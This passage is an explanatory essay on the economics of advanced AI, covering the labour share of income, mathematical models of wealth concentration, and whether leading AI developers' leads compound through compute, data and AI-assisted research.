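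Land and other natural resources are a more durable limit, since robots can't build more of them. But Trammell and Patel report that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. If that share stayed constant, a hundredfold increase in capital would lower its return by about 21%, and it would take a millionfold increase to halve it. By comparison, if labour earned a constant two thirds of income, a hundredfold increase would lower the return by 95%. The return could fall faster if resources proved hard to replace, because their share of income would then rise. Even then, the income that machine owners lost would go to landowners, who may be no poorer, rather than to workers.

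The most contested question is whether people would still pay for human work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as machines make goods cheap, spending will move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides a service is part of its value. This sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists, craftspeople and artists. He compares this to what happened when machines made food cheap. People spent a smaller share of their income on food and bought other things, and the share of American workers on farms fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2%.

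A simple example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows that this could work even if people care very little about the human touch. Suppose that machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services up to one:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

K and L are the quantities of capital and labour per person. With L fixed at 1, labour gets 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Capital's share collapses in this example even though machines can produce goods without any human labour, because once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

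Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the example allows no new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. The share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people have invented other things to buy. He adds that human services take time to enjoy, so better machine-made entertainment makes even a free human performance less attractive. Other things, such as natural beaches, may also stay scarce, and governments may never feel they have enough weapons if their rivals keep buying more.

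Recent American history supports him up to a point. Forethought cites a 2023 study in which Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Capital goods were also getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have helped workers, yet the labour share fell because new technology kept creating new uses for capital.

Imas replies that performers are too narrow a group to judge by, and that the relational sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But most of these jobs exist partly because no machine can do them yet, so the figure doesn't show how many would remain because customers prefer people. His experiments measure that preference more directly. When he and a colleague told buyers that an art print was the only copy, its value rose by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI was involved.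 Nursing is very different from making art prints, though, so the result may not apply there.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Imas accepts that the labour share may well shrink and denies only that it will approach zero. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 discussion with Patel, he agreed that labour's share would go to zero if machines brought new varieties of goods fast enough and human services didn't. The outcome then depends on whether inventors can find new uses for machines faster than buyers lose interest in the old ones. Computing gives examples of both. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while, according to research by the economist Chad Jones that Patel mentions, the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. But rents for old AI chips have risen recently because better models gave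 the chips more valuable work. Imas says that nobody has data on how much people would pay to keep a person involved in each service.

### Who would receive the income

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from the premises, which he calls "basic math", but he disputes premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. People would have to remain the main owners of capital and make sound decisions about it among far more capable machines. Courts and governments would have to keep enforcing claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. He finds this implausible. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would end up with most of it. Otherwise, whoever controlled the systems might see no reason to honour old share certificates.

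On his account, the capital share may still rise, but today's shareholders and their heirs would not receive the income. If he is right, a lead in wealth matters only if its holders convert it into control of AI systems before the rules change. After that, the gap depends on force or political control, and the return on capital is a poor guide to it.

Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be a problem in itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. This is a fair reply to worries about poverty, provided that people without capital or valuable labour still get something to live on, which he thinks would take only a very small tax. It doesn't answer worries about power, and he concedes that the conversion of wealth into power is the good counterargument. In the last row of the table above, wages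 quadruple while the owners' total income rises fortyfold. Workers can buy more food and better medicine, but owners can outbid them for land, computing and political advertising.

A rising capital share would also matter less if more people owned capital. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell said in Patel's discussion that investing in the whole market is still fairly easy, because private companies make up well under 20% of the total value of firms, excluding tiny ones. But a family needs savings to invest, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

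### What the labour share shows so far

American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary official figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average for this decade is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*.

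The quarterly labor share estimates are less exact than they look. Indeed Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter when the estimate came out, and UA.News later gave 53.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced the second-quarter figure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It then called 53.0% a record low for the third quarter, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. A change of a few tenths of a point between quarters therefore means little.

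A broader measure gives a lower number. *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The two percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them isn't a further fall.

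Economists don't all agree that the labour share has been in long decline. Imas pointed out in Patel's discussion that statisticians have changed their accounting rules over the past few decades. He cited a paper by Atkinson that finds the labour share hasn't fallen at all if the rules are kept constant.

Even if the fall in labour's share is real, there is little sign that AI has caused much of it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg (2026), *'I don't think there's a floor'*, that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. In June 2026, Imas said that any effect of AI was hard to see in American employment data, apart from a possible weakening in the hiring of junior software developers. Daco does expect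 AI to concentrate gains in large firms at first, and he does not think there is a limit to how far labour's share could fall.

A falling labour share also does not prove that machines have become good substitutes for people. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is only 0.5. If technology doubles what each worker can do while the stock of machines stays the same, the capital share rises from 33% to 50%, because machines have become the scarcer input. Higher profit margins can also lower labour's share without any change in technology, and Roytburg reports that margins are at a record high.

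A more direct test is to add up the labour in a product's entire supply chain, including the work of building the machines that made it. Trammell said in Patel's discussion that capital's share by this measure has stayed at about 50% for American computers and electronics. If AI were removing people from production altogether, that share should start to climb towards 100% for at least some goods.

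## Whether wealth concentration reaches a steady state

A rising capital share makes owners richer as a group, but it doesn't determine whether the gaps among them keep growing. Luck alone concentrates wealth, so those gaps can grow even if no owner has any skill or advantage.

### Fortunes that differ only in luck

Suppose four people each have $100, and every year each fortune rises or falls by 20% with equal chance. If the outcomes split evenly, after two years one person has gained twice and has $144, two have gained once and have $96, and one has lost twice and has $64. The average is still $100, but three of the four are below it. A 20% change is also more dollars for the richest person than for the poorest, so the spread keeps growing.

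In what economists call random multiplicative growth, everyone has the same expected growth rate, and the volatility, σ, measures how far a fortune typically strays from it in a year. After t years, the variance of log wealth across the population is σ²t, which grows without limit. With a volatility of 20% and an equal start, the richest 1% hold about 9% of all wealth after 25 years, 37% after 100 years and 75% after 225 years. *Far from equilibrium* (Berman, Peters and Adamou, 2016) points out that one person would in practice end up with everything. The physicists Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard coined the term wealth condensation for cases where a vanishingly small fraction of people holds a sizeable share of wealth.

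The richest 1% own a growing share of wealth, but chance keeps changing who they are. Their advantage doesn't compound, because a large fortune has no better prospects than a small one. Someone who is twice as rich as a neighbour today has only a 69% chance of still being ahead after 25 years, and a 60% chance after 100.

Trade can have the same effect. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (Moukarzel, 2011) models people who trade in random pairs, staking a fraction of the poorer person's wealth each time. Suppose the stake is always 20%. A poorer person who wins once and loses once ends up with 96% of what they had, so even at fair odds they gradually lose their wealth. By Moukarzel's formula, one person eventually owns everything unless the poorer person wins more than 55% of trades. If the poorer person wins 60%, wealth settles into a stable distribution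 in which the richest 1% hold about 6% of the total.

This result depends heavily on the rule for setting the stake. If the loser gives up a fraction of their own wealth instead, the richer person risks more than they can win, and fair odds don't lead to condensation.

### How sharing limits the spread

Berman and colleagues add a stabiliser to random growth. Each year, everyone pays a fraction τ of their wealth into a pool and receives an equal share of the pool:

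yearly change in wealth = random growth − τ × (own wealth − average wealth)

If the reallocation rate, τ, is 2% and average wealth is $100,000, someone with $1 million pays $20,000 and gets $2,000 back. Someone with $10,000 pays $200 and also gets $2,000. τ stands for the net effect of everything that moves wealth between rich and poor, including taxes, benefits, wages and rents.

If τ is positive, the distribution has a steady state. At the top it follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people richer than some amount w is proportional to w<sup>−a</sup>. The exponent a follows from a steady-state formula that Barros, Martins and Anteneodo (2026), in *A Fokker–Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model*, derive for a similar model:

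a = 1 + 2τ/σ²

A lower exponent means more wealth at the very top. With an exponent of 3, one eighth as many people have over $20 million as have over $10 million, compared with about a third as many when the exponent is 1.5. The table applies the formula to a volatility of 20%.

| Reallocation rate | Pareto exponent | Share of the richest 1% in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 3 | 7% |
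| 2% | 2 | 14% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 1.25 | 45% |
| 0 | No steady state | Rises towards 100% |

Even a reallocation rate of half a percent prevents complete concentration, but it leaves the richest 1% with almost half of all wealth, so a limit on concentration doesn't rule out extreme inequality.

Barros and colleagues also model a pool that pays more to the poor instead of paying everyone equally. This reduces overall inequality but doesn't change the exponent, which measures how quickly the top of the distribution thins out. The exponent depends on how much the rich pay in and how volatile their fortunes are, and hardly at all on which poorer people receive the money.

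### Two readings of the American record

Berman and colleagues fitted their model to the share of wealth held by rich Americans from 1917 to 2012. They simulated a million people and searched, year by year, for the reallocation rate that made the simulated share match the recorded one. Smoothed over ten years, the rate never rose above about 2%, and it was negative from the mid-1980s on. They had expected taxes and welfare spending to keep it positive, and write that the result "came as a shock".

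When the rate is negative, people with below-average wealth pay those above the average, and the model has no steady state. Even at the highest positive rate reported in the paper, the distribution would have needed about 50 years to get close to a steady state. The paper compares a single year's wealth data to a photograph of an explosion, which doesn't show how far apart the pieces will end up.

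In *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, Blanchet (2022) finds that the richest 1%'s share of wealth has been rising towards a finite level. He projects that it will settle at 37–38% if conditions stay as they were in 2019.

Berman and colleagues and Blanchet disagree mainly because they use different figures for the volatility of individual fortunes. Berman and colleagues use the volatility of the Dow Jones stock index, which averages about 16%, while Blanchet's estimate for the top of the wealth distribution is close to 40%. If the richest 1% start with 25% of wealth, luck alone raises their share over thirty years to 32% at the lower volatility and to 66% at the higher. The actual share rose by more than ten points between the late 1970s and 2019. Luck therefore explains too little of the rise at 16% volatility, so the model needs an extra flow of wealth from poor to rich,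 but it explains too much at 40%, so something must have been holding large fortunes down.

Blanchet's volatility estimate seems closer to the truth. The relevant volatility is how differently individual fortunes move. Many rich people own a large part of a single company, so their fortunes can diverge, whereas a fall in an index takes the same percentage from everyone who holds it. Blanchet inferred his figure from changes in the shape of the distribution since 1962, but two surveys that follow the same families over time show similar amounts of movement.

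Berman and colleagues' model also gives everyone the same average growth rate, so if the rich save or earn more, the difference can only appear as negative reallocation. Their result therefore shows that something favoured the rich by about that much, but not that poor Americans were paying them.

Blanchet separates these influences. The table gives his breakdown of how the wealth of the richest 1% grew, after inflation.

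| Source of change, 1979–2019 | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Income and capital gains of members | +7.7% |
| Spending by members | −11.8% |
| Movement of fortunes up and down | +9.0% |
| Births and deaths | −1.8% |
| Inheritance | +1.1% |
| Total growth | 4.2% |

On average, members of the top 1% spent more than they took in. The group still got richer, because people whose fortunes had risen kept replacing people whose fortunes had fallen. If this is right, American wealth became more concentrated for forty years even though the typical large fortune was shrinking. A rising top share is therefore poor evidence that individual leads compound.

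Blanchet's spending figure is somewhat suspect, though, because he calculates it as what remains after accounting for income and changes in wealth. He also assumes that everyone who holds the same class of asset gets the same capital gain, so a founder whose own shares soar appears in his data to spend very little. Some of the variation he attributes to spending is probably investment luck. This matters less for his projection, which depends only on the total movement in wealth, than for explaining what causes that movement.

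His finite ceiling also depends on conditions staying the same. They changed around 1978, when a long fall in concentration became a long rise that a projection of the earlier trend would have missed. The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much they would have to change to eliminate the steady state. With a variance of 0.16 and large fortunes shrinking by 4% a year relative to the average, the exponent is 1.5, about what Blanchet observes today. If AI raised returns at the top by four percentage points more than it raised economic growth, and the rich didn't spend more, the shrinkage would stop and the steady state would disappear.

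### If wages stop keeping pace

Astuti (2022), in *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration*, proves a more general condition, which doesn't presuppose that a steady state exists. Each person's wealth follows this rule:

wealth next year = growth factor × wealth now + added income

The growth factor combines investment returns with the share of wealth that people don't spend. The added income is usually wages. The theorem has two main hypotheses:

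- On average, neither the growth factor nor the added income is lower for richer people than for poorer ones.
- Returns stay uncertain even for the largest fortunes.

Under these hypotheses, wealth concentration stays bounded only if average added income grows at least as fast as average wealth. If the ratio of average added income to average wealth goes to zero, the Gini coefficient rises towards 1. If added income does keep pace, the Gini coefficient doesn't approach 1, as long as the added income isn't itself too concentrated.

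Wages have this effect because they add a larger percentage to small fortunes than to large ones. A $50,000 salary can double the wealth of someone who has $50,000, but adds only 0.005% to a fortune of $1 billion. If wages become tiny compared with average wealth, little remains to offset the tendency of random differences in investment returns to spread fortunes apart.

The first hypothesis looks realistic for the United States. Blanchet estimates that since 1978, people between the median and the top tenth have spent 31% of their wealth each year, the next 9% of people 15%, and the top 1% only 9%. A steeply progressive wealth tax could reverse this pattern, and then the theorem would no longer apply.

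The condition can fail even while wages rise. If wages grow by 5% a year and wealth by 10%, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, the ratio of wages to wealth halves every 15 years. Workers would get richer faster than almost any in history, but concentration would still approach its maximum. The theorem gives no timescale for this, but the table of reallocation rates suggests that concentration could become severe long before the ratio reaches zero.

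Equal transfers could replace wages, since the proof doesn't depend on where the added income comes from. They would work better in one respect, because everyone would get the same amount, but they would have to grow with average wealth. A payment of $20,000 a year that rises only with consumer prices would eventually fail. One financed by a fixed percentage of all wealth would keep pace automatically, and is equivalent to a positive τ in the reallocation model.

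The choice of tax matters. Trammell and Patel write that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would slow the concentration of capital but not stop it from becoming complete. This is compatible with Astuti's theorem. If the richest people spend an ever smaller fraction of their wealth, consumption tax revenue and the transfers it funds grow more slowly than wealth.

Under the theorem, a payment counts as wealth on the day it arrives, even if the recipient spends it all within the year. A population living entirely on transfers could therefore satisfy Astuti's condition without ever owning any capital. For ownership to stay widespread, people would need to save part of what they receive.

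### Unequal returns and unequal saving

The differences in returns discussed so far come from luck, but some differences last. Blanchet cites two 2020 studies that found wealthier people earn higher returns, one of Norway by Fagereng and colleagues and one of Sweden by Bach, Calvet and Sodini. This could be because some people earn higher returns every year whatever their wealth (type dependence), or because wealth itself raises returns (scale dependence). Only scale dependence makes a lead in wealth compound, and a simple correlation between wealth and returns can't distinguish the two.

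Trammell and Patel's clearest case for scale dependence is Piketty's evidence on American university endowments. From 1980 to 2010, larger endowments earned higher returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Spending $10 million on investment research would take 0.1% of a $10 billion endowment but 10% of a $100 million one.

A small lasting advantage in returns may have little effect on wealth concentration until it exceeds the reallocation rate. Suppose that rate is 2%, luck plays no part, and 1% of families permanently earn higher returns than everyone else. If their returns are one percentage point higher, their share of wealth settles at 2%. With an advantage of two points it settles at 10%, with three points at 35%, and with four points at 51%.

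Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, describe a similar threshold in a model of trade where the richer party is more likely to win. Flat redistribution prevents a partial oligarchy only while it outweighs this advantage. When they fitted a version of the model to 14 European countries, all were near the threshold. If the model is right, a small change in policy or technology could have a large effect. But the fit assumes that each country is close to its steady state, which Berman and colleagues warn against assuming.

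Trammell and Patel include equal saving rates and equal returns among the conditions for inequality to stabilize after full automation, but they expect both to stay unequal. Differences in saving widen the wealth gap faster when returns are high. If one family reinvests all its income from capital and another reinvests 80%, the ratio between their fortunes doubles every 72 years at a 5% return. At the same saving rates and a 50% return, it doubles every 10 years.

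#### Who takes the right amount of risk

Even with equal saving and equal opportunities, the way people invest would matter. The Kelly rule tells an investor how much to risk in order to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays as much as the stake. The rule is to stake 20% of their wealth each time. After 100 bets, each dollar typically becomes:

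- about $2.40, if they stake 5% each time
- about $7.50, if they stake 20%
- about 3 cents, if they stake 50%

The boldest investors do best on average because a few of them become extremely rich, but nearly all of them are ruined. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the Kelly criterion when they invest will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. If the rich also have better opportunities, the winners will come only from those who were richest at the start. Everyone else's only chance of catching up is to take unusually large risks, which will probably bankrupt them.

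This result describes an infinitely long run, and someone who nearly follows the Kelly rule falls behind slowly. In the example, someone who stakes 15% instead of 20% takes about 540 bets to fall behind by a factor of two. If AI advisers become cheap, most investors could also follow the rule, provided they were willing to accept the risk. The Kelly result therefore seems less worrying for the next few decades than unequal saving or unequal access.

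#### Access to private companies

Investors already have unequal access to private companies. Trammell and Patel calculate that the share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% when they wrote in December 2025. In their example, the sultan of Oman could buy shares in xAI, but an ordinary American saving for retirement couldn't. Savers did have some indirect exposure to private AI developers, because listed companies such as Microsoft owned parts of them.

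They attribute the trend mainly to the growing importance of ideas and technology that outsiders struggle to value. A company can't reveal much about its technology without helping competitors, so small investors will pay less for its shares than large ones who can investigate it privately. They expect this to continue, though AI might make such companies easier to value. Extreme inequality would further weaken the case for going public, because most people would have hardly any money to invest.

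A stock market listing lets the public invest but doesn't undo the advantage of earlier investors. Suppose a company grows from $1 billion to $500 billion in its ten years as a private company, then lists its shares and doubles in value over the next ten. Its early backers earn 86% a year while it is private, and public investors earn 7% a year after it lists. The 86% doesn't account for losses on the many start-ups that fail. Judging how much AI listings reduce inequality requires knowing how much of the companies' growth is still to come when they list.

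At present, private markets are probably too small to produce a runaway lead alone. If private firms earned five percentage points more than public ones, an investor who held both in proportion to their size would earn only about one point more than someone who could buy only public shares. That advantage is below the threshold in the example above, though it would be well above it for a fortune held entirely in successful private companies.

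Growth at private companies has also created new fortunes, because much of the gain goes to founders and early employees rather than to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because the systems' owners would then receive the founders' share too.

### Death, heirs, failure and spending

Blanchet's figures suggest that death breaks up large fortunes only slowly. Births and deaths took 1.8% a year from the wealth of the top 1% in 1979–2019, and inheritance put 1.1% back. Even a 100% tax on estates above $100,000 would lower the top 1%'s share of wealth by only 1.5 percentage points in the long run. An estate tax applies once a generation, which leaves decades for new fortunes to form and old ones to grow, and longer lives would weaken its effect further.

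Marriage can reverse the division of estates among heirs. If a couple with $100 million leave $50 million to each of two children, and both children marry someone equally rich, the next generation has two couples with $100 million each. Dividing estates shrinks a family's fortunes relative to the average only if the family has more children than average or its heirs marry poorer people. Blanchet estimates that the overall effect of marriage and divorce is close to zero.

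Business failure has a more ambiguous effect. It ruins some rich families and makes room for others, but the risk of failure is also part of the volatility that concentrates wealth. If rich people cut their volatility from 40% to 20% by spreading their money across many companies, while their fortunes still shrank by 4% a year relative to the average, the Pareto exponent would rise from 1.5 to 3. Wealth would become much less concentrated, but the same families would stay at the top for longer. Better investment advice from AI could therefore reduce both inequality and social mobility.

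The remaining drain is spending, the largest in Blanchet's breakdown. Trammell and Patel expect it to become the only limit on family fortunes after full automation, when an heir who wasted the money could no longer rebuild it by working. Families would then have more reason to put their wealth in trusts that limit how fast heirs can spend it. Charitable foundations might grow even faster. American law generally requires them to pay out 5% of their assets each year, but with returns of 20%, a foundation could meet that requirement and still grow by about 15%.

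There is also a limit to how much anyone can spend. A fortune of $200 billion that earns 5% a year brings in $27 million a day. Astuti studies a model in which people consume a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Spending pulls fortunes below a certain threshold back towards normal, but fortunes above it tend to grow faster than their owners spend. The model economy can look stable for a very long time until one person crosses the threshold by luck, after which concentration rises without limit.

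This is hard to rule out with American data. Blanchet's estimates of spending only cover fortunes up to 2,000 times the average income, or roughly $160 million. He estimates that the average member of the top 1% spends 9% of their wealth each year. Someone with $200 billion would have to spend $18 billion a year to match that rate, which seems difficult unless they gave most of that money away.

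## Whether leading AI developers pull away from the rest

The wealth of early investors in an AI developer will keep growing faster than that of other owners only if the company stays ahead of its competitors. A leading developer can extend its lead because its revenue buys compute, its users supply data, and its models help build better models. Competitors can weaken each of these advantages by copying the leader, undercutting its prices or finding outside funding.

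### Revenue buys compute

A developer with a better model attracts more customers and spends their payments on chips, which make its next model better. This loop widens the developer's lead only if doubling its compute more than doubles its revenue.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate the strength of such a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score combining more than 50 benchmarks. By the estimates they use, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the top ECI score has recently risen by about 16 points a year, so each point has come with about 7% more revenue. At that rate, doubling compute would raise revenue by about 36%, which isn't nearly enough to pay for another doubling.

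This is a very rough figure for the whole industry, and it may overstate the feedback loop, since people also spend more on AI as they learn what to do with it. But a single developer could gain far more than 7% from being one point ahead if customers leave its rivals. Whether a lead grows depends on how strongly customers respond to it, which nobody seems to have measured.

Leading developers lose much of the revenue to competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers who can switch to a free model won't pay much more for a slightly better one. Users also keep a large part of the value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on how much money people would accept to give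 up chatbots, and the total far exceeded what the companies earn.

The loop also matters less while investors pay for most of the compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect and much less on current revenue. A follower with little revenue can therefore keep up if investors believe in it or if it belongs to a company like Google or Meta. If investors become more cautious, revenue will matter more and the loop will get stronger.

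### Use supplies data and experience

When customers correct a model or abandon a failed task, they give its developer information that could improve the next version. Moggi treats these interactions as a free input to production. The developer with the most users receives the most input, and a better product then attracts more users.

Whether this makes a lead compound depends on how quickly the returns to extra data diminish and how readily customers switch. Farboodi and colleagues derive a condition for this in a model that compares tasks, but the same arithmetic works for competing products. Suppose one product has twice as much data as another, which makes it 19% better. If it therefore sells more than twice as much, it also collects new data more than twice as fast, and the ratio between their stocks of data grows. If it sells only 70% more, the ratio shrinks.

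In the model, spillovers can remove this divergence. If data from each task improves performance on some other task, and a chain of such links connects all tasks, no task stays far ahead in the long run, however readily buyers switch. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, creates a similar spillover between AI developers. It lets a follower acquire some of what the leader learned from its customers without having those customers.

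This loop is the hardest of the three to test. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what developers spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish some.

### AI speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI systems, though none of them can yet design its own successor unaided. If better models make researchers more productive, the developer with the best model may also improve its models fastest.

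Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if staff and compute stay constant. This requires the technology's growth rate to rise as the technology advances. A lead between two isolated developers with the same staff and compute would compound under the same condition, because the more advanced developer would improve by a larger percentage each year.

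In their rough calibration, progress meets the condition if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". To see what the difference means, suppose that a discovery makes training 10% more efficient:

- The developer can train a model that scores about 0.6 points higher with the same compute.
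- At 9% per point, this model makes research between 5% and 6% more productive.
- The extra research eventually yields another 5–6% of efficiency, which in turn yields about 3%, and so on until the effect dies out.

At 15% per point, each round would be about as large as the one before. Above 15%, the rounds would keep growing.

In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure the share of work that AI leads, not the speed of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

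The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and both trend upwards. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. They find these numbers hard to interpret but see a clear upward trend. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

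A shortage of chips could keep the leader from pulling away. AI can't make an experiment finish sooner if it is waiting for chips, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. AI may also be making only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots in an orchard, building on a common complaint among researchers that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the leader's agents will soon run out of easy improvements, and a follower's agents can make the same ones later.

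Acceleration doesn't have to favour the leader, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if organisations share improvements, progress across the field can become self-amplifying even when no organisation could achieve this alone. Suppose a 1% advance by one developer raises its own output of discoveries by 0.6% and its rival's by 0.5%. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but when both advance by 1%, each one's discoveries rise by 1.1%, so the field speeds up. The gap between them still closes, because a developer that is 1% ahead makes only 0.1% more discoveries than its rival and would need to make 1% more to stay as far ahead.

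How much a leading developer's progress helps its rivals depends on what it publishes, how often researchers change jobs, and whether it sells its best model. A rival can pay to use today's Claude to improve its own AI, but not a model that Anthropic keeps to itself.

### When a leader invests more than its follower

These loops make it possible for a leader to pull away, but the leader also has to choose to keep investing. A comfortable leader might prefer to collect its profits. Economists have studied this choice for decades.

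*Investment and Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) identifies conditions under which a leading firm invests more than its rivals in every period. The main ones are that a firm gains more from an improvement when it is already ahead and less when its rivals are ahead. These conditions are common where an improvement is worth a fixed amount per customer.

Suppose one developer has 300 million customers and another has 100 million, and an upgrade costs $2 billion and earns an extra $10 per customer. The leader pays for the upgrade because it would earn an extra $3 billion, but the follower doesn't because it would earn only $1 billion. If 20 million customers then switch to the leader's better product, the next upgrade is worth $3.2 billion to the leader and $0.8 billion to the follower, which widens the gap in their incentives to upgrade.

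The follower catches up if it can copy the upgrade for $0.5 billion once the leader has shown how to do it. It may also catch up if the leader has already made the easy improvements and must pay $4 billion for the next upgrade.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) look at what the two firms stand to win and lose. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, two firms spend effort to move the gap between them, with some luck involved. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profit, although other effects, such as the cost of the effort, can outweigh this. Say that the leader above earns $12 billion a year and the follower $2 billion:

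| If the follower draws level | Each firm then earns | Leader loses | Follower gains | Who has more reason to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They start a price war | $4 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | The leader |
| Customers want two good suppliers | $8 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion | The follower |

AI developers fit both rows to some extent. Cheap open models keep pressure on prices, so a leader has much to lose if rivals catch up. Many companies also want a second supplier in case the first fails or raises its prices. The theory assumes that firms weigh costs against profits, which fits AI developers less well because they have been spending investors' money in the hope of profits much later.

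### How often the lead has changed

The top AI model has changed often since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, 17 more models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

This count exaggerates how often companies overtook each other. Epoch AI counts every change in the top-scoring model, including when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. It also counts any increase in the score, even one well within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI held the top spot from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. So the record is compatible with one company staying ahead by frequently replacing its own models.

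Still, OpenAI's lead was tiny. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, and the plausible range for each spanned more than ten points. OpenAI had led for ten months without moving clearly ahead of its closest rival, so its lead wasn't compounding. By early September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on a different index, published by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis (2026), and Meta ranked third among laboratories.

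Revenue is a harder test of the first loop, because OpenAI began with a large advantage. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, according to Sherwood News. Anthropic has said its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Cloutier and colleagues also give a figure above $65 billion. The Business Times put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in mid-August.

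If these figures are right, a company with about a sixth of the leader's revenue overtook it in less than two years. That company may not have stayed ahead. At the end of September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's rate was close to $70 billion. A jump from $40 billion to $70 billion in under two months is surprising, so one of the figures may be wrong or measure something different. Whichever company is ahead now, OpenAI's early revenue did not give it a lead that grew automatically.

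### The leaders and everyone else

The leading developers could stay close to each other while pulling away from the rest. Open models are a useful measure of that gap because anyone can get them without the leaders' permission. From January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the earlier leader, the lag grows to six months. Other measures give similar answers:

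- An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months and about 7 points.
- On Artificial Analysis's index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates. It scored 51, against 60 for the best closed model.
- On a test of reasoning from photos of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months.

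The gap may have widened slightly, but followers have stayed within months of the leaders for more than three years. This is fairly strong evidence against runaway leads so far. The true gap is probably larger than the measured one, however. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The comparison also leaves out leading companies' unreleased models.

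#### The cost of staying at the frontier

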